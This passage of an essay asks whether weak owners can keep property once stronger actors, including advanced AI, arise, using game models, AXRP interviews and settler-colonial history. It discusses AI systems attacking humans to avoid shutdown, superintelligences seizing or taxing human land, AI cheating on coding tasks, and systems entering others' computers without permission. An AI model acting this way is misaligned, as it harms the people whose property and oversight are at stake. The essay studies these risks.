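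Peace is possible if the shift is smaller or slower. If the rising party's chance of winning rose only to 50 per cent, the total would be 92, and the two could reach a deal. A deal would also be possible if the original shift took four periods instead of one, because the declining party could take the entire yield in the meantime. Its prospects would then be worth about 58, slightly more than the 56 it could get from an immediate war. If the AI transition took only about two years, as Christiano thought plausible, there would be very little time for such payments.

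When some actors grow much faster than others, the patient actor loses relative power. Even if it wants only to be left alone, it may have a strong reason to start a war. The expansionist has to plan for that, and may arm itself earlier or try to disarm the patient actor first.

If the patient actor is already so weak that it would certainly lose, W is zero and it has no reason to attack. In the example, there is then no war, but nothing stops the rising party from demanding almost everything, which leaves the weaker side close to the position of Hume's creatures. Even between closer rivals, peace may not protect the holding. In the version where the rising party's chance of winning reaches only 50 per cent, the amount the declining party could win by force still falls from 56 to 40 in one period, so it can expect worse terms.

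### Can a ruler's promise be made believable?

A strong party can make its promise more believable by giving someone else the power to punish it if it breaks the promise. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the English crown did this after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced King James II with William and Mary.

Earlier Stuart kings had demanded forced loans and dismissed judges who opposed them. In 1672, Charles II suspended payments on much of his debt. Lenders were wary of a king who could break his word whenever he needed money. After 1688, Parliament controlled taxation, the crown lost its power to dismiss judges at will, and everyone knew that a king who overstepped could lose his throne. The government could then borrow far more. Its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, most of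 it to pay for war with France.

According to North and Weingast, the crown could raise more money because it had become less able to cheat its lenders. The new arrangements increased what it would lose by cheating them. Parliament was also strong enough to cheat, but many of its members were wealthy men with reason to protect property, and it had to share power with the crown and the courts.

Later historians and economists have questioned how much of this was due to the new constitution. Gregory Clark, in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996), found no sign in rates of return or land prices that private owners felt safer after 1688. He concluded that their property had long been secure. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh, in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006), found that the government's borrowing costs remained high and unstable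 for decades, and that wars affected them more than reforms did. David Stasavage, in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* (2002), argued that lenders' confidence depended on which party was in power, and was higher under the Whigs, whose supporters included many of the government's creditors.

If Stasavage is right, lenders could trust the state when people with their interests were helping to run it, and the constitution protected them less when those people were out of office. The crown also needed new loans for each war and would have lost future credit if it defaulted. A patient owner with 2 per cent of the world's wealth might have neither advantage, because it would have few votes and a neighbour that could supply itself with everything would not need its money.

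A weak owner might still be safe if it held its property under the same rules that protect the strong from each other. A court that let one powerful firm seize a village's land would give every other firm reason to worry about its own land. This protection depends on the firms seeing the village's case as similar to theirs. The Europeans in Hume's example enforced property rights among themselves while ignoring those of the Indians.

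## Would advanced AI systems have reason to respect human property?

An advanced AI system might respect human property because it gains by doing so, or because its developers trained it to obey the law regardless. Most of the detailed arguments concern self-interest, which would matter most if that training failed.

### Living among machines as retirees

The economist Robin Hanson thought people should rely on law rather than on machines sharing their values. In the blog post *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he compared people choosing what sort of robots to build with someone who has to emigrate. The emigrant would look for a country where employers wanted his skills, the shops were good and cheap, and thieves were rare, rather than choose by what the inhabitants tell pollsters about their values. A retiree would want much the same but care less about the employers.

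Hanson thought that once robots were vastly more capable than people, people would be like retirees, with few skills to sell. They would mostly need the robots to be law-abiding enough to respect their property. He expected the robots to need some law to keep the peace among themselves, and he thought people could prosper if the same law covered them. He did not expect the robots to keep a special law for humans out of kindness.

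A British retiree's flat in Portugal is protected partly because it is in the same land register as her neighbours' homes, so an official who could strike out her name could strike out theirs. Her neighbours also have reason to respect her ownership because they earn money from her, expect to grow old themselves, and know that the British government might complain on her behalf. AI systems might have none of these reasons.

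### Turning a conflict into trade

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think trade could give AI systems a reason to respect human property. Salib told Daniel Filan in AXRP episode *44* (2025) that how capable AI systems treat people will depend significantly on how people treat them, including the legal status people give them. AI systems are now their owners' property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that this status would push people and human-level AI systems into a conflict that leaves both worse off.

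A company that owns an AI system owns all its working time, so any time the system spends on other aims is a loss to the company. The company therefore has reason to shut down or retrain a system whose aims differ even moderately from the company's, and the state would back the company. A system that could plan would expect this and have reason to act before the company does.

Salib and Goldstein reduce the situation to a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. Shutting the AI down counts as an attack by people. An attack by the AI is anything it does that might permanently stop people from pursuing their goals. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

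| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for it in both cases, and the same is true for people. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had held back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and it arises partly because Salib and Goldstein assume that attacking is better than defending. They acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game.

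Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down. Giving it a right not to be deleted might help, but not reliably. In one version, people who respect this right but still exploit the AI get 3,500, and the AI gets 1,500 if it obeys. Neither side could then do better by changing its behaviour. But if a one-sided attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of that amount would give the AI at least the 1,000 it could get by fighting and people at least the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because whatever it gives the AI comes out of their own share.

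Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. A contract in which the two sides promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue. Smaller bargains are easier to enforce. For example, people might supply computing power in return for a cure for a cancer.

In one example, a buyer and a seller each get 1 if they make no deal and 3 if both keep their side of a deal. Without a court, either could cheat and get 5 while the other got nothing, so sensible people would not make a deal. If a court made the cheater pay damages, cheating would bring only 2, and both would prefer to keep the deal.

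Each bargain creates new value, while an attack can only seize what already exists. Whether enough trade would follow to keep the peace depends on the repeated-game condition from the previous section. In the table, attacking a peaceful opponent brings 2,000 more than peace does. If peace also brought later trade worth 100 a period and d were 0.95, an attacker would give up only 1,900 in future trade and still gain. Trade worth 150 a period would raise that loss to 2,850 and leave the attacker worse off. Even then, each side would have to trust the other to choose peace, because a side that expected an attack would do better to attack as well, getting 1,000 rather than nothing.

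A patient actor might have little to trade. If a village farms by hand and sells nothing to machines, they would lose no future trade by violating its property rights.

Salib and Goldstein also limit their claims to AI systems of moderate power, which could do great harm but could not be sure of winning a war. A much stronger system might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain useful for longer than many others think, because of *comparative advantage*. Suppose an AI system earns $1,000 from an hour of research but could instead use that hour to clean an office. It gains by paying a person $100 to do the cleaning, even if the person takes all day.

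But comparative advantage shows only that trading with the cleaner is better than ignoring her. She also needs land for housing and food, and that land might earn more as a site for solar panels. If so, a system that could take the land without penalty would gain more from taking it than from her work.

### The fear of being next

Episode 48 of AXRP presents an argument for property rights that does not depend on people being useful. The guest, Guive Assadi, is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. He imagines people living entirely off property such as land and shares, while AI systems do the work, keep their wages and own most of the world's property. If he is right, people would keep what they own, but their share of the world's property would be much smaller.

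Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose property he values at about a trillion dollars. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide the money, and Alaskans could not win a war against them. Assadi thinks the other states hold back because each would wonder whether it was next.

Assadi cites war communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks confiscated most of Russia's land and factories after 1917, as evidence that seizures also discourage work. He told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent, urban wages by about two-thirds, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 per cent. Alec Nove's *An Economic History of the USSR* broadly supports the output figures. It puts 1921 output at 21 per cent of its 1913 level for large-scale industry, 31 per cent for all industry, and 60 per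 cent for agriculture, so Assadi's 80 per cent fits large factories better than industry as a whole.

Confiscation was not the only cause, since Nove's comparison spans both the First World War and a civil war. In *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (2011), Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison found that the economy did much worse in the civil war than in the world war. That fits Guive Assadi's account, but it does not separate the damage done by confiscation from that done by fighting. Assadi's original essay adds Cambodia in the 1970s, perhaps the most sustained attempt to abolish all property, but mass killing there makes the effect of confiscation even harder to isolate.

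Applying these cases to AI raises a further problem. The Bolsheviks took grain from the peasants who had to plant the next crop, so harvests fell. Taking land from people who produce nothing need not reduce output, an objection Filan raised in the interview. AI systems could deny property rights only to people who do no useful work.

Assadi replied that the line between the useful and the useless would move. Newer, more capable AI systems would eventually make the least capable of today's working systems obsolete, and those systems would then live off their savings, as people do. If they helped to rob the useless now, they would set a precedent for others to rob them later. Assadi compared them to people who plan to retire, who have reason to oppose a rule that those who do not work shall not eat.

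This argument works only if the A systems expect to become obsolete and cannot protect themselves in some other way. Filan pointed out that progress might end, leaving one kind of system that nothing would ever replace. Assadi answered that such systems would still depend on weaker ones. If the best systems did 60 per cent of the work and weaker ones did the other 40, then by robbing humans the best systems might frighten the weaker ones into demanding higher pay or refusing to work. Filan replied that the best systems could take over the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them, which human conquerors cannot do. Assadi thought the weaker systems might destroy their computers first, and that simple, repetitive jobs would always suit small, cheap systems.

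The precedent also has to cover both people and obsolete machines. *On Owning Galaxies* considers whether many AI systems with aims of their own might uphold one another's property, much as countries keep to international law because war is often worse for them. Such an agreement could leave people out. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that twenty superintelligences with different aims would naturally cooperate with one another but not with humanity, partly because people could not reason reliably about the systems' code. A rule might then protect an old AI system that other machines could inspect, but give people no protection.

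Assadi replies that people would not need to understand the most advanced arrangements to keep their property. A man selling ice cream on a beach does not understand how Amazon is organised, yet Amazon does not take his cart. Assadi adds that this holds only if both sides started out in the same system of property. He gives the lack of a shared system as one reason why Tasmania, the worst case of dispossession he discusses, is a poor guide to AI. But the ice-cream seller is also protected by police and courts that Amazon does not control.

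Filan offered farm animals as a counterexample. People who worry that AI systems may one day treat humans badly could set a good example by not killing pigs, but most of them still eat meat. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about such a precedent, whereas AI systems would know from the start that more capable systems were coming. He also said that animals do not respect one another's lives, so there is no shared rule for people to break. His first answer is stronger, but the meat-eaters Filan had in mind already know the argument about precedent.

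A single breach might also cause respect for property to collapse. Filan suggested that each powerful system might have a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing something, after which the others would have less reason to respect property. With 200 such systems choosing independently, the chance that at least one would seize something would be 63 per cent. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning, but hoped the systems would police one another, since a breach would threaten them all.

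In conversation, Assadi guessed that the risk of human extinction or enslavement was roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AI systems had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not. Much of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that one system quickly becomes far more powerful than everything else. He conceded that property rights would be a poor solution in that case, because a system that could do everything it needed by itself could take everything from everyone.

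It is also unclear who would pay to build a machine that keeps its own wages. Assadi suggested that developers could train systems to hand over their earnings willingly, or could own a share in each system. Filan objected that a developer who could train a system to give away its wages could presumably train it to do whatever people wanted, so property rights would add little. Assadi expects the first systems to be easy to train, but he thinks the aims of later ones may drift and that property would become important then.

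### A ruler that lives off its subjects

Even a single dominant machine might have a selfish reason not to take everything. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson compared a roving bandit with a *stationary bandit*, who settles down and rules. The roving bandit takes all he can carry because the next bandit will take anything he leaves. The stationary bandit expects to collect every year, so he takes part of each harvest as tax, leaves the farmers enough to make planting worthwhile and keeps other bandits away.

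Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies this logic to a machine that makes paperclips and does not care about people. The machine needs zinc, which people own. Thompson weakens people's position one step at a time.

At first, governments can still punish theft, and they do so if a theft costs people more than the punishment would. The machine expects this, so it buys its zinc instead of stealing it. Thompson accepts that people might tolerate smaller thefts, just as societies tolerate some crime. This leaves small owners less protected. If the machine takes a farm worth $1 million and stopping it would cost $10 million, a government that compares only those two figures will not intervene.

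In the next case, the machine is too strong to punish, but equally strong machines control other territories and people can move. Taking everything would drive people and their production to a rival that takes less, so the machine may prefer to take only part. Suppose it could take 100 at once and then only 20 in each later period, or take 60 in every period. Taking everything would gain it 40 now but lose it 40 in each later period, so by the repeated-game condition it takes only part as long as d is at least 0.5. This protects people who can take their livelihoods with them, such as translators, but not farmers, who would have to leave their land behind.

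Thompson then removes the rivals, so that people are trapped with one machine. That machine is Olson's stationary bandit. The same condition applies, but in this case the machine's later takings fall because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. Thompson expects such a machine to be very patient, because it has no natural lifespan. But its patience also depends on how fast it could grow by using the zinc immediately. If it could double its resources every year, one tonne now would be worth as much to it as two tonnes a year later. With yearly periods, d would be 0.5 however long the machine expected to last. In the example above, the machine would do better to take everything if it could grow any faster than that.

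A patient machine would not give its subjects secure property either, because it would leave them whatever amount made them most productive. Thompson says the same logic applies to slavery, since a rational owner would give enslaved people food, education and healthcare if that increased their output. A community that wanted to leave its forest standing while it deliberated for centuries would produce almost nothing to tax, so the machine would gain little by letting it keep the forest.

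In the last and bleakest case, the machine has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing only what they need to live on, leaving little to steal. To get more zinc, the machine then has to pay in advance. It will do so if buying the zinc, after allowing for the delay, is worth more to it than ignoring people. Thompson adapts this argument from Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The threat to stop producing a surplus works for zinc that nobody has refined yet, but not for land or buildings, which already exist.

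In his model, Thompson assumes that the machine wants what people produce. He defends this with the comparative-advantage argument that a superintelligence might leave zinc production to people and use its own capacity for harder problems. In his conclusion, he briefly considers a machine that needs nothing people own. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, and that people might pay it to reduce any accidental harm it caused. But a machine with no use for human work could still want the land people live on or the sunlight that falls on it. Once governments could no longer punish such a machine, nothing in Thompson's model would restrain it.

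### Training machines to obey the law

If self-interest does not lead AI systems to respect property, owners depend on systems that respect it even when they could gain by taking it. The dispute that followed Lermen's January 2026 essay, *On Owning Galaxies*, concerned whether developers can build such systems. The essay criticizes the expectation that people will own vast resources in space because their property rights survive the arrival of superintelligence. It asks readers whether they would hand over the universe or keep it if a much less intelligent species had built them and told them to do whatever it said.

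The writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Jan Kulveit similarly object that legal title is a human convention that machines need not adopt. This is a good reason not to assume that machines will respect property, but people build these machines and might train them to follow the convention. Lermen's thought experiment has a similar weakness, because the machine in it wants to keep the universe, and developers are trying to build machines that don't.

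One commenter on the essay described how property might survive. Developers already write rules for how their AI systems should behave and train the systems to follow them. These rules resemble instructions to a good remote worker, and they would probably continue to require systems to serve their users and obey national law. If the training worked, governments could ask the systems for advice on managing the transition. Money and ownership might then last because the people in charge were already rich and nobody had time to replace the existing order.

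Critics answered that the training does not yet work well enough. For example, some AI systems cheat on programming tasks against their developers' wishes. The rules were also written largely for chatbots answering requests, and a system may follow them there but disregard them when it has a real chance to take control. Even if AI systems obeyed the rules, owners would not be protected from whoever wrote them. A company could change the rules to favour itself, although it would need many employees to cooperate and would have to avoid the government's notice.

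A machine can also obey the law without making anyone else obey it. OpenAI has instructed its models, in published rules, not to act as enforcers of law or morality. This is sensible for a chatbot, which might otherwise report its users on weak evidence. But a patient owner facing a stronger neighbour needs somebody to stop the neighbour from stealing, not just a machine that does not steal. If machines do most of the work of government, some of them will need authority to enforce the law and reliable limits on how they use it.

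In 2026, AI systems from more than one developer entered other organisations' computers without permission. These incidents show that training had not made the systems reliably respect other people's property, even while people could still switch them off. They do not show that better training will fail, or that more capable systems would try to take people's land and savings. They are also little evidence for or against Assadi's argument, because these systems had no property of their own to lose if ownership became less secure.

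Even if AI systems obeyed the law perfectly, owners would still depend on the content of the law. Under the California miners' codes, people lost claims that they left idle. A legislature could apply the same rule to land that a patient community had left unused, and AI systems trained to obey the law would help carry out the transfer.

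## What happened to weaker owners when settler societies expanded?

In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, British and American governments repeatedly promised Indigenous peoples in writing that they could keep their land. Neighbouring settlers were growing quickly in number and wealth, and they wanted that land. These promises are the closest historical test of whether legal title protects owners against an expansionist neighbour, and most failed within a few decades.

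### The Proclamation line of 1763

At the end of the Seven Years' War, Britain took over France's claims between the Appalachian Mountains and the Mississippi. In October 1763, George III issued a Royal Proclamation reserving this land for the Indian nations. Governors could not grant land there, and settlers already there had to leave. A nation could sell its land only to the Crown, at a public meeting of its own people. The next year, chiefs from 24 nations met British officials at Niagara and agreed to this way of selling land.

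The Crown had a selfish reason to keep the promise it made in the Proclamation of 1763, since wars with Indians were expensive. But it relied on colonial governors, two superintendents of Indian affairs and a few garrisons to guard a long border. In 1767, soldiers burned squatters' cabins in western Pennsylvania, but the squatters came back. That year George Washington privately told his land agent that he considered the Proclamation a temporary way to calm the Indians, and asked the agent to look for good land beyond the Proclamation line.

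British officials then moved the line themselves. In 1768 they bought a huge tract south of the Ohio River from the Iroquois, although Shawnees and Cherokees hunted there. Four years later the Army gave up Fort Pitt, its main post in the area, to save money.

The treaties the United States made after independence did no better at keeping settlers out. *Governing the United States and tribal rights* describes a Shawnee chief who peacefully confronted Americans invading his territory. The Kentucky militia killed him while he carried a copy of the treaty and an American flag.

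### Only one lawful buyer

The United States kept the rule that only the government could buy Indian land, and the Supreme Court explained the rule's legal basis in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823). No Indians took part in the case. One side traced its claim to purchases from the Illinois and Piankeshaw Indians in 1773 and 1775, and the other had bought from the American government.

Chief Justice John Marshall ruled for the buyer who had acquired the land from the government. Under his doctrine, the European nation that "discovered" a region gained the sole right to acquire land from its inhabitants, by purchase or conquest, and the United States had inherited this right from Britain. Indians could lawfully occupy and use their land, but American courts would not recognise its sale to anyone other than the United States.

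The rule gave tribes some protection against speculators who might bribe a few people to sign away everyone's land. It also lowered the price tribes could get. Suppose a tract is worth 50 to the tribe and 200 to settlers. Competing buyers might bid close to 200, but a single buyer needs to offer only a little more than 50. If the tribe thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of keeping the land by refusing, it may accept slightly more than 10.

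In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) examined American treaties to test whether the government had used its military strength to pay less for Indian land, and concluded that it had. The government had paid about $800 million for the land by the twentieth century, according to an article from the Independent Institute. That is about 42 cents an acre averaged over the whole contiguous United States, while the government charged settlers at least $1.25 an acre for much of the nineteenth century.

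### A court victory without an enforcer

In the Treaty of Holston (1791), the United States guaranteed the Cherokees all the land they had not given up. The federal government was supposed to enforce this guarantee, but in 1802 it also promised Georgia that it would buy out Indian land in the state as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. Once the Cherokees refused to sell more land, the government could not keep both promises.

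By the late 1820s, the Cherokees had a written constitution, a newspaper and many settled farms. Georgia declared their laws void and barred Indians from testifying against white people in its courts. It also arrested Samuel Worcester, a missionary living among the Cherokees without a state licence, and sentenced him to four years' hard labour.

In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia kept Worcester in prison until the following January and distributed Cherokee land to its citizens by lottery. President Andrew Jackson, who supported moving the Cherokees west, did not intervene, and the ruling did not order him to.

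In 1835, a small group of Cherokees signed a treaty selling all the nation's eastern land for $5 million. The Cherokee government protested that the group had no authority to sell it, but the U.S. Senate ratified the treaty. In 1838, soldiers rounded up most of the Cherokees who remained. About 16,000 people had to move to what is now Oklahoma, and by a common estimate about 4,000 died.

Guive Assadi argues that this was a mistake even from a selfish American point of view. Thomas Jefferson had earlier encouraged tribes to take up modern farming, expecting that they would then need much less land. Assadi thinks this policy was working until Jackson abandoned it, partly out of racism and partly because the government lacked the police to keep white people off Cherokee land. He adds that the broken treaties made other tribes less willing to negotiate and worsened later wars. But the United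 States made dozens of treaties with western tribes in the 1850s, so any loss of trust did not stop the government from acquiring land by treaty.

In Filan's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi estimated that farming tribes might have needed about 10 per cent of their land. Filan pointed out that Jefferson's plan would therefore still have taken a great deal from them. Assadi agreed and called the plan a "semi-coerced sale" that was economically rational but not necessarily just. A patient owner would hardly feel secure under a policy that left it with a tenth of its land.

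### Gold in the Black Hills

The Fort Laramie treaty of 1868 set aside roughly the western half of present-day South Dakota, including the Black Hills, for the Sioux. It barred outsiders from settling there and required three-quarters of adult Sioux men to sign any later sale for it to be valid. The United States Army was supposed to keep intruders out.

In 1874, an Army expedition reported gold in the Black Hills, and miners poured in. Soldiers removed some of them at first, but in November 1875 President Ulysses Grant privately decided to stop keeping them out. War followed in 1876. The Sioux won the Battle of the Little Bighorn but lost the war. Congress then refused to pay for any more of their food until they gave up the Hills. Only about a tenth of the men signed, so in 1877 Congress took the land by passing a law.

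The Sioux could not sue over the loss of the Black Hills until Congress passed a special law in 1920. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $105 million, which consisted of the land's 1877 value of $17.1 million plus 5 per cent simple interest for each year since. Compound interest at the same rate would have brought the total to about $2.6 billion, so the award was roughly 4 per cent of that amount. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land back.

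### New Zealand after Waitangi

In 1840, about 2,000 Europeans lived in New Zealand among perhaps 80,000 Māori. In the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi, the Crown guaranteed Māori undisturbed possession of their lands, forests and fisheries for as long as they wished to keep them. They could sell land only to the Crown, as under the 1763 Proclamation. Most chiefs signed a Māori text that differed in meaning. Under that text, they kept their full authority as chiefs and gave the Crown a right to govern. The English wording also varies between copies, and a University of Nebraska–Lincoln project compared 43 versions.

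The governor was responsible for protecting Māori land and was also its only lawful buyer. Settlers gained their own parliament in 1854, and by 1858 they slightly outnumbered Māori. In 1860, the governor started a war by trying to complete a purchase at Waitara after a senior chief, Wiremu Kīngi, had forbidden the sale.

In 1863, British troops invaded the Waikato region, and the settlers' parliament passed the New Zealand Settlements Act. The Act allowed the government to confiscate land in any district where a considerable number of Māori had rebelled. People who had stayed out of the fighting could lose their land too, although they could claim compensation. The government confiscated more than a million hectares and later returned or paid for part of it. A land court helped transfer much more land without confiscation.

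This promise protected Māori less as the settler population grew. In 1840, a few thousand settlers depended on Māori for goodwill and food. Within a generation, the settlers had a parliament, a majority and thousands of British soldiers, and no longer depended on Māori for either.

### Who paid for the fighting

Settlers were more likely to fight for land when somebody else paid for the war. This is a main argument of *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney 1994), an economic study of relations between American Indians and white settlers. *Trade or raid* (Candela and Geloso 2020) develops it by distinguishing the people who gain from a war from those who pay for it.

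Suppose settlers value a valley at 100. They could buy it for 40 or take it in a war that costs 150. If they pay for the war themselves, buying leaves them 60 better off and fighting leaves them 50 worse off. If taxpayers elsewhere cover 120 of the cost, fighting leaves the settlers 70 better off, so they prefer it to buying, even though the country as a whole loses 50.

Anderson and McChesney compared the numbers of treaties and battles over time. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but there were more battles than treaties over the next three decades. Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to a standing army, which replaced militias of settlers who had borne the danger themselves. Consortium News quotes them as saying that such an army creates "professional soldiers whose personal welfare increases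 with warfare". According to an article in The American Conservative, they also thought land was harder to buy on the Plains because land claims were less clear among the nomadic peoples there.

The timing fits their explanation, but the counts cannot show that the army caused the change. Congress ended treaty-making in 1871, so there could be no later treaties even when relations were peaceful. The battle counts also probably omit many small fights, as Friedman (2014) notes. Wars also helped to create the army. Windisch (2018) describes how a heavy defeat by Indians in the 1790s convinced American politicians that they needed one.

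A peaceful treaty could also be a very bad bargain. Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, summarises his computer analysis of the wording of about 600 treaties and later agreements made between 1784 and 1911, which he ranked by harshness. The terms became harsher in the 1820s, when treaties still far outnumbered battles, and he attributes this to the growing power of the United States. He found little sign that the 1871 change in who handled agreements made a difference to the terms. Anderson and McChesney would count a forced sale in the 1820s as trade, but a patient owner would still have lost its land. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) therefore models the violence and pressure that came before negotiations.

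Candela and Geloso found one place where settlers stayed at peace with their neighbours for more than a century. French farmers known as Acadians lived beside the Mi'kmaq around the Bay of Fundy, in what is now eastern Canada. The Acadians' government barely taxed them and rarely sent soldiers to help, so they would have had to fight at their own expense. By contrast, in 1665 France sent about 1,200 soldiers to Quebec, a colony of 3,215 people, and the soldiers fought the Mohawks.

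Another explanation is that the Acadians did much of their farming on tidal marshes they had drained, so they competed less for Mi'kmaq land. In any case, a weak government could not protect the Acadians from anyone else. Britain deported most of them in 1755, and other settlers took their farms.

### How much land was lost

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest estimate of Indigenous land loss in the United States. It draws on treaties, court records, maps and tribes' own publications, and compares the places where each tribe once lived with its officially recognised land today.

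| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Area where at least one tribe had a documented presence | 7.01 million km² |
| Area with a recognised tribal presence today | 0.43 million km² |
| Reduction in that area | 93.9% |
| Reduction when each tribe's land counts separately | 98.9% |
| Tribes with no recognised land today | 42.1% |
| Average share kept by tribes that still have land | 2.6% |

The 93.9 per cent figure is the better measure of how much land Indigenous peoples lost as a group. For the higher figure, Farrell and colleagues counted an area once for each tribe with a historical presence there, which produces a starting total of 54.9 million km², about seven times the area of the contiguous United States.

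Both figures are rough. Farrell and colleagues counted a tribe as present in a whole county even if it used only one corner, which exaggerates the loss. But they may have missed some historical land, and their present-day total includes large areas of Oklahoma where other people now own most of the land, both of which would understate the loss. Their figures also combine land that tribes sold willingly with land that others took by force or fraud.

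The land that tribes kept was often less valuable to the new economy. Outside Oklahoma's tribal statistical areas, it was 24 per cent less likely to lie over oil and gas basins. It was at lower elevation and less rugged on average, which usually helps farming, but it received less rain.

### Tasmania and the widest gap in power

Britain settled Tasmania in 1803 without a treaty with its Aboriginal people. As sheep farms spread across their hunting grounds, the two sides fought a war in which Aboriginal fighters killed more than 200 colonists and suffered much heavier losses. In the early 1830s, the government moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most of them died. Descendants of Tasmania's Aboriginal people still live there and elsewhere in Australia.

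Assadi calls Tasmania the most plausible case he knows of in which taking everything was clearly rational for the stronger side. He says the Tasmanians had been cut off from the mainland for about 12,000 years and had lost many technologies, though he notes that scholars dispute some of the details. He told Filan that the case is a poor guide to AI, partly because the gap in power was enormous from the start. Filan replied that the gap between people and AI systems will presumably become that large one day. Assadi expects people and AI systems to have shared a property system for a long time by then.

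Assadi also says that the Tasmanians had no authorities the British could negotiate with. But the historian Henry Reynolds argues in *Fate of a Free People* (1995) that some groups stopped fighting and left after negotiating with the government's agent, George Augustus Robinson, who promised that they could keep a place in their own country. If Reynolds is right, the Tasmanians could make a bargain with the British but had no way to enforce it.

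The Cherokees are a better test of whether a shared system of property protects the weaker side. They traded with Americans, adopted similar farming methods and brought their claims to the U.S. Supreme Court, yet they lost their land. But they did not fully share a property system with Georgians, because Georgia barred them from testifying against white people in its courts.

### How far the comparison holds

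Diseases brought by Europeans killed many more Indigenous people than battles did. Friedman attributes most of the population loss among American Indians to disease. The power gap between settlers and Indigenous people grew partly because the Indigenous population was shrinking. A patient actor that grows slowly would not face the same collapse. But settler numbers also grew very quickly, and Māori would probably have become a minority in New Zealand eventually even without the epidemics.

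Weak policing explains some of these cases better than others. A government with cameras, satellites and more police could have found the squatters of 1767 and removed them each time they returned. But soldiers drove out the Cherokees on federal orders, and New Zealand's parliament authorised the confiscations there, so better policing would have made both easier to carry out.

Indigenous owners also had fewer legal rights than a patient actor might have today. Under Georgia's ban on Indian testimony, a white man could rob a Cherokee family in front of ten Cherokee witnesses, and none of them could testify against him. A future owner with full rights would start from a much stronger position, but to keep it, the owner would need enough influence to stop a growing majority from changing the rules the way Georgia did when it wanted Cherokee land.

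Settlers also had more use for the land than for the people living on it. Assadi told Filan that after conquering northern China, the Mongols considered killing its inhabitants and turning their fields into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to collect taxes instead. The Mongols gained more from taxing Chinese farmers than from killing them. Settlers brought their own farmers, so they had less to gain from leaving the existing owners in place.

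Most Indigenous owners held no shares in the newcomers' banks, railways or mines, so their wealth did not rise as the settlers grew richer. Many tribes received yearly payments for land they had sold, which gave them a small claim on the American economy, but the government held the money and could stop paying. Some treaties allowed officials to withhold a year's payment from anyone who drank alcohol.

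## When have weak owners kept their holdings beside stronger neighbours?

Many weak owners have done better than the Cherokees and the Māori. Some tiny countries have survived for centuries beside large ones, and some religious minorities and old landowning families have kept their property under governments they could not have resisted.

### Why fewer countries disappear

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal uses *state death* to mean a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), she reports that a state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945. That is about 43 deaths, when there were about a third as many states as there are now. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period. Since 1945, countries have often interfered with their neighbours but rarely absorbed a whole recognised state.

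*The Territorial Integrity Norm* (Zacher 2001) describes a similar decline in the use of force to change borders. Land changed hands in about 80 per cent of territorial wars before 1945 and about 30 per cent afterwards.

Fazal and Zacher both give much of the credit to a *norm*, a shared standard of proper behaviour, against taking another state's territory by force. Fazal's book *State Death* argues that the United States imposed this norm on the world. But nuclear weapons also made large wars more dangerous after 1945, and trade gave countries a cheaper way to get foreign resources. The counts alone don't show how much each cause contributed.

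Later research suggests that the change was smaller. According to *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), attempts to conquer parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Challengers now tend to seize a small region and then try to avoid a war over it. A patient country therefore has more reason to worry about losing a province than about ceasing to exist.

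Lemke's study of states and unrecognised territories, such as Somaliland, raises another doubt. According to a summary by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the norm seems to have lowered death rates more for the unrecognised territories than for sovereign states, although a rule about recognised borders should mainly have helped the states that had them.

Fazal found that about half of the states taken over by force since 1816 later regained their independence, often after nationalists had resisted the conqueror. Poland took more than a century to regain its independence, and by then everyone who had lived in the original state had died.

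### Tiny countries

Neither Liechtenstein nor Monaco could stop a neighbour's police force or army. Liechtenstein has about 40,000 people and has had no army since 1868, and Monaco covers about two square kilometres of the French Riviera.

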